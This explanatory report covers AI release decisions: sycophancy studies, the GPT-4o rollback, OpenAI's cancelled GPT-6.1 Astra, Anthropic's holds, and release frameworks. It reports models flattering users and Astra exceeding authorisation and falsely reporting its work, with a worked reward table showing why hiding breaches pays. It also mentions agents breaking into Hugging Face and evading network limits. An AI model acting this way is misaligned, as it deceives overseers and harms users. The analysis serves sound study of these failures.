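Engagement may differ from what people say they want even when no slow effect is involved. *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2025) compared two feeds for each of 806 American Twitter users in February 2023. One contained the first ten tweets picked by Twitter's algorithm, which ranked tweets by predicted engagement, such as replies or time spent looking. The other contained the ten most recent tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants rated all the tweets in random order and said whether they wanted to see more like each one.

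The table shows how the engagement feed differed from the chronological one, in standard deviations.

| | Difference |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed in tweets | +0.47 |
| Hostility towards a political out-group | +0.24 |
| Reader's feelings about their own political out-group | −0.17 |
| Reader wants such tweets, all subjects | +0.06 |
| Reader wants such tweets, political only | −0.18 |

Twitter's own A/B tests had found that people spent more time on the platform with the engagement feed. That finding was probably correct, but participants only slightly preferred the engagement feed's tweets overall, and they preferred the political tweets in the chronological feed.

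Milli and colleagues then built a third feed from the ten tweets that each person most wanted to see. It contained less anger and hostility than the engagement feed, but it could still harm public debate, because the reduction came mainly from removing tweets from the other political side and hostility towards the reader's own side. Hostility towards the other side stayed about the same.

The third feed could draw on only about 20 tweets per person, and the sample was younger and more Democratic than Twitter users in general. The study also covered only a single moment. Milli and colleagues discuss earlier experiments on Facebook and Instagram that found no significant effect of the ranking algorithms on political hostility after up to three months.

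A newer study suggests that the result depends on which behaviour a platform treats as a choice. Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026), in *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, collected feeds from 715 American users of X (formerly Twitter). The values in posts from accounts people followed matched their own stated values moderately well (an average correlation of 0.30). The values the algorithm promoted correlated slightly negatively with their stated values (−0.15), more so for Democrats than for Republicans. Likes and reposts matched people's values, but replies matched them much less, probably because people often reply to argue. X has weighted a predicted reply up to 27 times as heavily as a predicted like. The study is observational, and its data on individual engagement come from only 149 people, so this explanation still needs to be tested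 in an experiment.

### Sycophantic advice about personal conflicts

A reply to a personal question can affect someone who never uses the chatbot. Cheng, Lee and colleagues tested this in three experiments with 2,405 Americans, published in *Science* in 2026 as *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*. Their October 2025 preprint reported two of the experiments, with 1,604 people.

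In the first two experiments, participants imagined being in a conflict where readers of an online forum had judged them in the wrong, then read a reply that either endorsed or criticised their behaviour. In the third, 800 people recalled a real conflict and discussed it over eight turns with a sycophantic or a critical model. The sycophantic model endorsed users about as often as leading commercial models do. The table gives the effect of sycophancy on scales from 1 to 7.

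| | First imagined conflict study | Second imagined conflict study | Live chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief that they were in the right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to repair the conflict | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |
| Rated quality of the reply | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
| Likelihood of returning | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |

An A/B test that recorded ratings and return visits would favour the sycophantic model on both measures. Neither captures the effect on the other person in the conflict, who may now be less likely to get an apology. In the messages participants wrote to that person, 75% apologised or admitted fault after a critical reply, compared with 50% after a sycophantic one.

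In the second study, some participants were told that a human had written the reply and others that an AI system had. Participants rated the supposed human more highly, but the sycophantic reply changed their judgement by about the same amount in either case. Labelling advice as AI-generated therefore seems unlikely to protect users.

The experiments compared endorsement with disapproval and had no neutral group, because participants often took neutral replies as agreement. Some of the difference may come from critical replies making people more willing to apologise. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) compared a sycophantic model with a neutral one in a later experiment with 1,099 people. After one conversation about a conflict, users of the sycophantic model placed no more blame on the other person than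 users of the neutral one, and were no worse at seeing that person's point of view. This is a reason not to treat the whole effect in the table as harm caused by flattery, although the later experiment's outcomes are different from willingness to repair, and Cheng and Lee worked on both papers.

The live-chat experiment also measured participants' intentions right after one conversation, so it can't show whether they later made up with the other person or whether they should have.

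### Several weeks with a chatbot

Ibrahim and colleagues ran a longer experiment, in which they randomly assigned 1,364 people to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging model, or to no AI. Those with a model discussed personal topics with it every other day for three weeks. Compared with users of the neutral model, users of the sycophantic one felt better after their conversations and found them more helpful. But they reported lower satisfaction with their real social lives (5.51 against 5.70 on a seven-point scale). They spent as much time with other people as the neutral group did.

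The loss is small, and the team had registered the measure in advance as exploratory. In a separate experiment, 500 people tried all three models without labels, and 54.6% chose the sycophantic one. People who chose it were more likely to say it understood them best, while those who chose the challenging model were more likely to value its objective advice.

How much people like a chatbot can also change with repeated use. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) asked 2,028 British adults to talk to a chatbot for 5 to 10 minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers made some versions warm and eager for a relationship, and others cool and formal, by adding a fixed pattern to the model's internal activations or subtracting it.

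In the first session, participants rated the warm versions 11 points more engaging on a scale of 100, but by the twentieth the lead had fallen to 4 points. Over the same month, users of the warm versions felt 6 points sadder on average about conversations ending, and this gap widened. They also became more inclined to seek AI companionship in future. Moderately warm versions scored highest for both appeal and attachment, and participants found warm and cool versions equally helpful.

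A short test would therefore have overestimated how much people would like the warm versions later. It would also have missed the growth in attachment, although much of that came in the last week, when participants were about to lose daily access. Kirk and colleagues found no discernible benefit to psychological or social health after four weeks. This is weaker than a finding of harm, and it doesn't show what happens to people who talk to a companion for hours a day.

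Other randomised trials did not find a general harm. In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025), three weeks of daily conversation with a companion chatbot had no significant effect on loneliness or social health compared with word games. Chatbot users reported a stronger desire to connect with others after one and two weeks. *AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2026) tested Flourish, an app designed to improve students' wellbeing. Loneliness fell over the semester among students with and without the app, but it fell faster among those who had it, and they also did better on positive moods.

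The longer-term evidence is more worrying but harder to interpret. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) surveyed 1,182 users of the companion service Character.AI and reached 439 of them again about a year later. Sustained companionship predicted lower wellbeing, apparently through less contact with other people. But the study did not randomly assign users to a chatbot, so people whose social lives were already deteriorating may have been more likely to keep using it. The researchers adjusted statistically for the 63% who dropped out, but such adjustments depend on assumptions about why people left.

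The trials suggest that the effect depends on how a chatbot behaves and what it is for. They give developers little reason to assume that users will be better off with a version they like more in the first week.

### The case for deferring to users

A developer who overrides users' choices needs another standard, and that standard will reflect somebody's view of how people ought to live. Users know things about their lives that developers and researchers don't. Cheng and colleagues count lower willingness to repair a conflict as a harm, and usually it is, but a person who has been mistreated may have good reason not to apologise. In the live chats, the researchers had only one person's account of each conflict. Users' choices are also harder for a company to skew towards its own opinions than a measure of "wellbeing" that it designs itself.

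Milli and colleagues acknowledge that economists have traditionally trusted choices more than survey answers, because people may say what they think the researcher wants to hear. Given time, people also correct some mistakes through their choices. Google's users learned to ignore poor advertisements, and Kirk's participants grew less fond of the warm chatbots. If an adult prefers a sympathetic listener to a critic, refusing to provide that listener for the adult's own good is paternalistic, especially when the measured loss is a fifth of a point on a seven-point scale.

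This is a strong argument for letting people choose an agreeable chatbot, but a weaker one for training every chatbot to win approval. People's choices are good evidence of what serves them only if they can judge what they are getting, but Cheng's participants often described the sycophantic models as "objective", "fair" or "honest". Users also can't consent on behalf of the person waiting for an apology.

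A company that follows engagement isn't neutral either. Someone at X decided how much a reply should count compared with a like, and a different weight would have produced a different account of what users prefer. A developer must also pick a default, because most people will never change it. Offering a choice of styles avoids some of the paternalism, but Ibrahim's results suggest that many users would choose the sycophantic style and that it would still affect them.

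### The cost of better evidence

The easiest remedy is to ask people what they want when they have time to reflect, as Milli and colleagues did for each tweet. Experts from seven platforms who met to compare such methods agreed that using survey answers in ranking can help keep users. But survey answers are scarcer than clicks, which makes them harder to train on. Reflection may also do little against sycophancy, because if a chatbot has convinced a user that she was right, she will probably still think a week later that it gave her good advice.

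Measuring later outcomes deals with this better, but it takes more time and people. A trial needs about 390 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect as small as the one on social satisfaction. Ordinary users may not answer a survey weeks later, and those who do may not be typical. The release schedule is an even bigger obstacle. The four GPT-5 models in OpenAI's simulation study came out within about seven months, so a three-month trial of one would often have ended after its successor was in use.

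A company can release the new version and still keep a small random group on the old one for months. *The Consumer Welfare Effects of Online Ads* (Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues, 2024) analyses a nine-year experiment on Facebook in which a random 0.5% of users saw no ads. According to Collis's slides on the experiment, platforms that run thousands of A/B tests a day keep such holdout groups to measure the combined effect of all the changes. This is useful because adding up the measured gains of the changes that won their tests will usually overstate the total, due to the winner's curse.

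For a service with 500 million users, a 0.5% holdout group is 2.5 million people. If the new version harms one user in 5,000, as in the example, and one in 1,000 suffers the same harm anyway, the holdout group would have about 2,500 cases and an equally large group on the new version about 3,000. Chance couldn't plausibly explain a gap that large. But the company would still have to record the harm, run two models for months and withhold a version that most people prefer from 2.5 million users. By the time the difference was clear, the new version could already have harmed nearly 100,000 people.

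## Three releases withdrawn or held back

OpenAI found out within three days that its GPT-4o update of April 2025 was a mistake. The flattery was visible in the replies, so OpenAI could detect it without a long holdout test. In September 2026, OpenAI cancelled a model called GPT-6.1 Astra before release, after internal tests. That November, Anthropic announced that it had postponed some releases and the training of its next model.

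### GPT-4o: good numbers and uneasy testers

In 2025, according to OpenAI, a new version of a ChatGPT model went through four kinds of check.

1. Offline evaluations. The model answers fixed sets of questions that test mathematics, coding, chat and personality. OpenAI treats the results as a proxy for how useful people will find the model.
2. Hands-on checks. Experienced model designers spend a long time talking to the model and judge whether it behaves as it should. Staff call these "vibe checks".
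3. Safety evaluations. A bad result here could block a launch, but the blocking tests mostly covered direct harm by malicious users. OpenAI also tested for hallucination (made-up facts) and deception, mainly to track progress.
4. Small A/B tests. The company compares users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, their choices between pairs of replies, and their usage.

For models that might be unusually capable, OpenAI added tests for severe risks such as cyberattacks and biological weapons.

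The company's Model Spec, a public description of how its models should behave, explicitly discouraged sycophancy, and some of its researchers were studying emotional reliance on chatbots. But none of this work had produced a test that an update had to pass.

The April update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial on their own. They included new ways of using people's feedback, fresher data, and changes to memory, the feature that carries information about a user from one conversation to the next. One change used thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as an additional reward signal. A thumbs-down is useful because it usually means something went wrong, but users also tend to favour agreeable replies. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together had weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

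Changes that look harmless separately can have a large effect together. As an invented example, suppose that a frank reply and a flattering one are equally likely under the reference policy, and the frank one leads by 0.10 points of reward. Three changes each take 0.04 points off this lead. With $\beta = 0.02$, the exact solution to the penalised objective gives these results:

| Changes included | Frank reply's lead | Share of flattering replies |
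|---|---|---|
| None | 0.10 | 0.7% |
| One | 0.06 | 4.7% |
| Two | 0.02 | 27% |
| All three | −0.02 | 73% |

Each change alone adds about four percentage points, so a team that added up the separate effects would expect flattery in 13% of replies. OpenAI evaluated the combined model before launch, but none of the evaluations measured flattery, so they did not reveal the jump.

Some of the expert testers said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, although sycophancy wasn't on their list of things to look for and some were more worried about its tone and style. OpenAI had to choose between good test results and a few testers' vague unease, and it launched the update because the users who had tried it liked it.

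The A/B test probably included many more people than the group of testers, but the larger sample didn't help reveal the fault, because people liked the update partly for its flattery. The testers' impression was the only evidence that pointed towards the fault.

OpenAI now says that the launch was "the wrong call", which is easier to see in hindsight. The company doesn't say how often testers had felt the same about updates that turned out well, and a developer that held back every update somebody disliked would release very little. But more testing could have made sense even if the testers turned out to be wrong. If there was a one in five chance of a serious fault, and another week of testing would have found it, waiting was worthwhile as long as releasing the fault would do more than five times as much harm as a week's delay.

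The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, OpenAI had concluded from early usage and user feedback that something was wrong. Late that night it removed much of the problem by changing the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before each conversation. On Monday 28 April it started returning everyone to the earlier version, which took about 24 hours.

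Two of the three causes of the gap were present. The reward was wrong because it overvalued replies that pleased users, and the release criteria were incomplete because they set no limit on flattery. Fixing either might have prevented the launch.

On 2 May, OpenAI promised to treat hallucination, deception, reliability and personality as possible reasons to block a launch. It said it would block launches based on proxy measures or qualitative evidence, even when A/B tests looked good. It also promised to add tests for sycophancy and, in some cases, to let volunteers try a model before launch. OpenAI didn't specify how strong a tester's concern must be to stop a release, which was the difficult question in April.

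Nearly everything known about the internal decision comes from OpenAI. Its account is fairly credible, since a company has little reason to invent a story in which it overruled its own testers. Later experiments by Cheng and colleagues, in which people rated sycophantic replies more highly, support the explanation that user ratings helped cause the problem. But these experiments can't separate the effect of the thumbs signal from that of the other changes, and OpenAI has not published an experiment that does.

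### GPT-6.1 Astra: more persistent, less honest

On 28 September 2026, *The Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra. The company had planned to launch it in October in ChatGPT and in Codex, its coding agent. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, gave the company's account in a statement to journalists, which appears in ITPro's *OpenAI won't release next Astra model over safety worries*.

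According to Jain, the model had improved on "model laziness", the tendency to give up when a task becomes hard. But it "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within what the user had authorised, or for telling the user what work it had done.

Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* describes a model that handled complex tasks better than its predecessor but carried on without asking permission, sometimes using external tools or services where this could be unsafe. In tests, it was also more deceptive than the earlier model and sometimes gave false accounts of what it had done. OpenAI had seen a similar fault when GPT-5.6 picked the wrong virtual machines without asking.

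Jain described a trade-off between staying within scope and avoiding laziness when a model "hits friction". If a file is missing or a program crashes, the user usually wants the agent to find another way, but if a system refuses access, the agent should usually stop and ask. Training that rewards finished tasks encourages persistence in both cases unless the reward also treats them differently.

Such a reward can also encourage lying. Suppose that finishing a task earns one point, and that exceeding the user's authorisation costs three points if the grader notices. The grader notices every breach that the agent reports but only 20% of those it conceals. When the agent can't finish without a breach, it has three options:

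| What the agent does | Expected reward |
|---|---|
| Stops and asks | 0 |
| Finishes and reports the breach | −2 |
| Finishes and conceals the breach | +0.4 |

Hiding breaches earns the most reward unless the grader catches more than a third of the hidden ones. A larger penalty would help, but it would also give the agent more reason to hide the breaches it still commits. The numbers are invented, and Jain's statement doesn't cover how OpenAI rewarded the model, but the example shows why a model that becomes more persistent might also become less truthful about its work.

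A model that gets better at telling a crash from a refusal can become less lazy and also overstep less often. If it stays bad at this, it can only become less lazy by overstepping more often. Qwen-2.5-7B similarly kept both needless refusals and harmful compliance rare.

OpenAI seems to think it can repair the fault with more training. According to Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior*, the company will use the same base model for later versions of GPT-6, look for the root cause, and apply reinforcement learning that rewards the correct behaviour. It therefore scrapped one trained version but kept the expensive base model.

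This plan suggests that the learned reward was at fault, which would make the case an example of the first cause. That remains a guess until OpenAI publishes the result of its investigation. The release criteria worked better than in 2025 because this time they covered the properties that had got worse. A developer that ranked the two models only by how many hard tasks they finished would probably have chosen GPT-6.1.

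Neither Jain's statement nor the coverage in ITPro, Engadget and Digital Trends includes the name of a test, a score or a pass mark. "Didn't quite meet the bar" sounds like a narrow failure, but "more deceptive than its predecessor" only compares the two models and doesn't show how far either was from passing. An outsider can't tell whether GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI had released earlier that month, would have passed the same tests.

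In *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, an article in the AI policy publication *Transformer*, Jackson (2026) credits OpenAI for the decision but argues that a private company shouldn't be the one to make it. The missing test results strengthen this argument, because if OpenAI had decided that the model met its bar, the public would have had just as little evidence for disagreeing.

Cancelling a release also protects only the people who would have used the model. As ITPro points out, most of the year's incidents with runaway agents happened during companies' own evaluations, and OpenAI didn't say whether it would keep testing GPT-6.1 internally. The company had separately paused training and tool use for its most capable models after an agent got around its network restrictions.

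### Anthropic's three holds

Anthropic's decisions became widely known on 30 November 2026 through *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, an essay by its chief executive, Dario Amodei. Amodei (2026) calls a complete halt to AI development "both infeasible and undesirable" but argues that companies need to slow down enough to steer safely. He also lists steps Anthropic had already taken on its own.

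News reports disagreed about what the company had stopped. The headline of Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, refers to a release, while the article underneath reports a delay of at least six weeks in training. CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) also applies the six weeks to a release. However, it quotes a passage from the essay in which Amodei describes two other holds and doesn't mention six weeks. Business Today's *Anthropic delays next AI model training by six weeks* keeps the training delay and the release hold apart, which fits Amodei's words better. Anthropic had made three separate decisions:

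| What Anthropic held back | Reason given |
|---|---|
| Pretraining of its next model, from November to January | To protect the model's weights from theft and improve its alignment |
| General release of new frontier models | Misuse classifiers were not good enough |
| Full internal use of one frontier model | To continue testing and strengthen monitoring and controls |

Pretraining is the first and longest stage of training, in which a model learns from a huge body of text. Weights are the numbers the model learns. Misuse classifiers are separate programs that screen requests and replies for signs of abuse.

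Anthropic delayed pretraining as a precaution, because it wanted stronger defences before it created a model that was more capable and more valuable to steal. The model didn't exist yet, so it couldn't have failed a test, and Amodei said that no safety or security incident lay behind the decision. Nolan reports rumours that Anthropic had found a way to use AI to defeat encryption, but the company hadn't confirmed them and some experts thought them exaggerated.

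The release hold was closer to a failed test. Amodei wrote that the classifiers were "not yet at the standard that we believe more capable models require". Because the classifiers were a safeguard around the policy, Anthropic could make the product acceptable without retraining the model. The problem with GPT-6.1 Astra was the model's own behavior, and a filter for malicious requests would do little to stop an agent that oversteps while helping an honest user.

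The release hold fits the second of the three causes, that the average score is the wrong way to judge a policy. A very capable model may serve nearly all its users well and still give a few malicious ones the means to do great damage, which hardly affects its average score. The pretraining delay fits none of the three causes, because there was no policy to rank or approve.

Anthropic's sceptics doubt that the delay means much. The Tech Trenches blog post *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that nobody outside the company saw the original November date or will see when pretraining starts. Anthropic also decides for itself when its safety work is good enough to proceed. Meanwhile, it kept selling new products and released the models Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November. According to Business Today, smaller research projects also continue during the delay.

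According to the same post, Anthropic had already warned investors in its IPO filing of 26 October that it had postponed pretraining a new model by more than a month. This is the best reason to believe that the delay is real, because a false statement in such a filing can have legal consequences. The filing also shows that the decision was at least five weeks old when the essay presented it to a wider audience.

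Mathur, in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, lists the main measures Anthropic says it is taking during the delay: moving more than 100 additional employees to safety and security projects, setting up restricted computing clusters for the most sensitive models, and fixing over 18,000 security issues in internal systems. These steps take more resources than a promise does, but the figures come from the company. The number of issues fixed is also hard to interpret without knowing how serious they were or how many remain.

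Outside evaluators may eventually be able to confirm some of this. CyberScoop reports that Anthropic has given "employee-like access" to its models to staff from METR and SecureBio, two organisations that assess AI risks, and from the consulting firm Accenture. But thezvi argues in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that companies have in practice given less access than that, partly to protect their intellectual property.

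### Who objected, and what the decisions cost

| | GPT-4o update | GPT-6.1 Astra | Anthropic's holds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who raised the concern | A few expert testers, then users | Researchers testing the model | Anthropic itself |
| Evidence that decided the matter | User approval (launch), early use (withdrawal) | Internal tests of scope and honesty | Weak classifiers (release), a judgement about future risk (training) |
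| Main known cost | Several days of harmful advice | A planned October launch | At least six weeks of training time and some later launches |
| Could the company reverse it? | Yes, within about a day | Yes, by releasing a repaired version | Yes, but without recovering the lost time |

In both OpenAI cases, people inside the company saw signs of trouble before the planned launch. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Cancels GPT-6.1 Astra Debut After Tests Flag Safety Concerns* reports that researchers flagged GPT-6.1's behaviour during testing. These researchers had tests and a standard that the model failed to meet, while the GPT-4o testers had only an impression. OpenAI had also changed how it used deception tests. In April 2025 they mainly tracked progress, but in September 2026 their results helped to stop a release, as the company had promised they could. The cancellation is consistent with that promise,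 but one case can't show that OpenAI would keep it when a launch mattered more.

It is hard to measure how much a company loses by waiting. Amodei called six weeks substantial, because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026), an Associated Press story, reports that Anthropic's shares closed 15.9% higher on the day of the essay. But Tech Trenches notes that funds that follow the MSCI share indexes had to buy the stock that same day, so the rise doesn't show that the market rewarded caution.

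An older case better shows how expensive holding back a release can be. In the summer of 2022, Anthropic finished training the first version of Claude and decided not to release it, partly to avoid starting a race. OpenAI launched ChatGPT about three months later, and the race began anyway. Anthropic released Claude later, but it had lost the chance to be first. TIME's *Inside Anthropic* estimates that the decision probably cost Anthropic billions of dollars. Amodei told the magazine that he suspected the decision was right but that it was "not totally clear-cut".

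A developer may withdraw a model too late to prevent harm. OpenAI restored the old GPT-4o in a day, but by then the new version had been validating people's doubts, fuelling their anger and encouraging impulsive decisions. OpenAI could not reverse what people did as a result, and it hasn't estimated how many people were harmed. A quick withdrawal also depends on the developer running the model on its own computers. If a company publishes a model's weights, anyone who has downloaded them can keep using the faulty version.

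This difference is a reason to wait when the possible harm is large and the delay is short, but not to wait indefinitely, because each month of delay keeps a better model from people it would have helped. None of the three public accounts includes an estimate of that loss.

### Releases that nobody hears about

These cases can't show how often a policy that wins on the main metrics turns out to be unfit for release. The nearest thing to a total is OpenAI's statement that it had made five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness since launching it in May 2024. If the withdrawn update is one of the five, the failure rate is 20%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.5% to 72%. Even this interval understates the uncertainty, because it treats GPT-4o as a random choice of model, when the case is well known because the update failed.

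Public records also leave out faults that companies fix quietly. Suppose two developers each plan 100 releases. The first has one release with a serious fault, which becomes public. The second has ten. It fixes six before launch and three afterwards without announcing it, and the last becomes public. Both developers have one known failure in 100, although the second trained ten times as many faulty models. The second may also have better release tests, since they caught six faults and the first developer's caught none.

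The GPT-4o case shows how easily a fault could go unrecorded. OpenAI had expected the update to be subtle and didn't announce it in advance. It first changed the system prompt, which alone removed much of the problem. If that change had fixed the problem completely, OpenAI might not have needed a rollback, and the episode might have attracted far less attention.

Publicity isn't random either, because a company gains from a story about its own restraint, especially while it is asking for new laws or selling shares. Anthropic had listed on the stock market 11 days before Amodei's essay appeared. Statements that embarrass a company or expose it to legal action deserve more trust, so OpenAI's admission about its testers and Anthropic's warning to investors are stronger evidence than either company's description of its high standards.

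The two holds of 2026 also have no outcome to check. Users never received GPT-6.1 Astra, so nobody knows how much harm it would have done or whether the internal tests overestimated the danger. Only the GPT-4o update passed its tests, reached the public and then proved unacceptable, which is direct evidence that favourable evaluations and A/B test results can miss a serious fault. Finding out how often this happens would require a full list of release candidates, which only the companies could compile at present. The list would have to include candidates that failed internal tests and those that the developer repaired after launch without saying so.

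## How companies write and apply release criteria

In April 2025, the GPT-4o testers had only a vague unease to weigh against good test results, because nobody at OpenAI had decided beforehand how much flattery was too much. A written release criterion states in advance what to measure, what result is good enough, who decides, and what happens if the policy fails. Companies use four main types of release criteria.

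| Type of criterion | Example | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Absolute limit | At most one severe failure in 100,000 conversations | Someone has to choose the limit and can later move it |
| No worsening against the previous version | A new feed may lose no more than 0.5% of clicks | Small permitted losses add up over many versions |
| Comparison with a human or other baseline | A driverless car must crash no more often than people do | The answer depends on which people, on which roads |
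| Judgement by a named person or committee | Two executives decide whether a risk is acceptable | The people who judge may gain from a release |

Most release decisions combine several kinds of criteria. The two leading AI companies define dangerous abilities in some detail but rely mainly on judgement to decide whether their safeguards are good enough.

### OpenAI's Critical threshold

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is the company's policy on new risks of severe harm and covers three areas of capability, including cybersecurity. OpenAI can still release a model that reaches a threshold in one of these areas, but it has to add safeguards first. The highest level, called Critical, requires safeguards during development too.

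A model is Critical for cybersecurity if it can either find unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended, important systems and build working attacks on them without human help, or plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target when given only a general goal. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra, the model it later released as GPT-6 Astra, was Critical. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that by 1 September the company had concluded that Astra met the threshold.

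Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known flaws into attacks. Those flaws might have been in its training data, so OpenAI built a second test from 20 serious flaws made public more recently. Astra did much better on it than GPT-5.6 Sol, the earlier model, and found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. In expert-led assessments, it broke out of a hardened browser and ran commands on the underlying computer. OpenAI based its conclusion on all of this evidence together. It had no pass mark to apply, because the definition doesn't specify how many systems count as "many".

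OpenAI then had to judge whether Astra's safeguards protected well enough against people misusing the model and against the model taking unauthorised actions. Two of OpenAI's tests compare Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol.

| | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Refused forbidden cyber requests in jailbreak tests | 59% | 91.5% |
| Tried to attack off-limits systems in a simulated hacking test | 56% | 0% |

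A jailbreak is a prompt designed to get around a model's refusals. The hacking test imitates an incident from July 2026, when OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity evaluation broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

Both results are large improvements, but neither shows that Astra is safe enough. If every jailbreak attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, someone who tried 26 would have a 90% chance of getting at least one past the model, though they would still face separate classifiers and account checks. The text of the announcement doesn't give the number of trials in the hacking test. Even after 100 trials without a hacking attempt, the true rate could still be 3%.

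OpenAI judged that the safeguards "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm", but didn't say what result would have been insufficient. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* criticizes the framework for the same reason, concluding that it isn't much of a commitment because its sections on safeguards generally don't specify a level of assurance.

OpenAI also reduced the risk by restricting access. A small group of testers would get Astra's most advanced cyber functions first, followed by defenders in a programme called Daybreak Blue. Everyone else would get the model with stricter limits. A model can therefore be acceptable for some users but not others. OpenAI expects the safeguards to interrupt some legitimate work, including defensive security work.

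OpenAI may soon apply different rules. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) cited the Hugging Face incident and Astra's abilities as reasons to strengthen the company's safeguards at every stage of training. Constantin's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported the same day that OpenAI was rewriting the framework, and put the computing overhead of its new monitoring at about 20%. A day earlier, Constantin's *OpenAI preparedness team* (2026) covered a *Financial Times* report that in July OpenAI disbanded the team responsible for assessing catastrophic risks. OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains.

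### Anthropic's "strong argument"

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in version 3.4 of July, also starts from dangerous abilities. It has four thresholds:

1. Known weapons. The model can significantly help someone with, for example, an undergraduate science degree to make and use chemical or biological weapons.
2. New weapons. The model can replace the rare experts whom a well-funded team would need to develop new ones.
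3. Sabotage. People rely on the model so heavily, and give it so much access, that it could plausibly commit sabotage that makes a later global catastrophe much more likely.
4. Automated research. The model can do the work of large, top-level research teams, or greatly speed it up.

Anthropic gives the most detailed numbers for the last of these. It would consider the threshold reached if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. It would also consider it reached if AI progress doubled in speed, automation was a plausible cause, and the trend seemed likely to accelerate further. Doubling means making two years' progress in one, so if a measure of capability normally grows 9-fold each year, it would need to grow 81-fold.

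The threshold is hard to apply even with these numbers. In July, Anthropic clarified that AI tools which only keep progress from slowing would not count, and acknowledged that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize". According to Reuters' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI improving*, METR found in November that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI. That figure may not be comparable with the threshold, which requires progress to be twice as fast as the fastest extended progress before AI contributed much, not just twice as fast as it would be now without AI. Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026), which summarises a *Financial Times* report, says that Anthropic had activated part of the policy by 19 November.

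At Anthropic, as at OpenAI, crossing a threshold doesn't automatically block a release. Anthropic recommends that any developer whose model crosses one make a strong argument that its models won't cause a catastrophe. The company plans to meet this standard for known weapons and lists protections such as misuse classifiers. But it doesn't promise to meet all of its recommendations regardless of what its competitors do. It also says it can't yet specify in advance which tests will be decisive.

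Anthropic's chief executive makes the final decision together with the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of carrying out the policy. They then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body set up to protect the company's public mission. They need approval from the board and the trust only when the decision depends heavily on *marginal risk*, the argument that Anthropic's models add little to the danger that other companies' models already pose.

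Anthropic publishes its reasoning in a risk report every three to six months, and adds a separate analysis when it releases a significantly more capable model. The argument about misaligned models in the August edition of its *Risk Report* (2026) has eight main claims, including that unknown, severe and pervasive misalignment is "very unlikely" and that catastrophic harm from it is "somewhat likely to be mitigated".

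Verbal probabilities like these are hard to combine. A conclusion that depends on eight independent claims has a 92% chance of holding if each claim is 99% likely, but only 43% if each is 90% likely. Anthropic's claims partly support one another, so the argument can hold even if some of them are false, but readers still can't calculate the overall risk from the wording. thezvi reports in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* that METR questioned the methods of an Anthropic risk report but agreed that the risk was low.

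Anthropic must get an outside review if a report covers a model that has crossed the automated-research threshold and the public version omits important information. The trust can also ask for one at any time. Anthropic chooses reviewers who have no financial interest in the company, and the trust must approve them. About once a year, another outside party checks whether Anthropic followed its own procedures, but not whether the resulting decisions were safe.

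Anthropic also sets itself public safety goals. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the company describes these as "no hard commitments" but says that missing them would reflect poorly on the company. One goal was to build an internal system that could find at least as many jailbreaks as the outside participants in its bounty programme. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) reports that the company met this goal in October, almost three months early. The goal is more useful than a general promise because it is specific enough for Anthropic to miss, but Anthropic itself assessed whether it had been met.

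### Whether ordinary behaviour can block a release

Neither framework would have stopped the GPT-4o update, because both concern extreme harm. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, thezvi objects that OpenAI's framework covers only harms that are plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either instantaneous or impossible to remedy. Flattery that gradually worsens people's decisions would not meet several of these conditions. Anthropic's policy likewise leaves less extreme concerns to the company's usage rules and research on social effects.

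According to Fortune (2025), OpenAI moved some risks out of its framework in 2025 and planned to handle them through its terms of service, including limits on political campaigning, and by monitoring released models. Legal requirements may have led it to address some of the removed risks again. In May 2026, OpenAI published a separate document, the *Frontier Governance Framework* (OpenAI, 2026), explaining how its practices fit laws such as California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the code of practice under the EU's AI Act. It covers harmful manipulation and loss of control, among other subjects.

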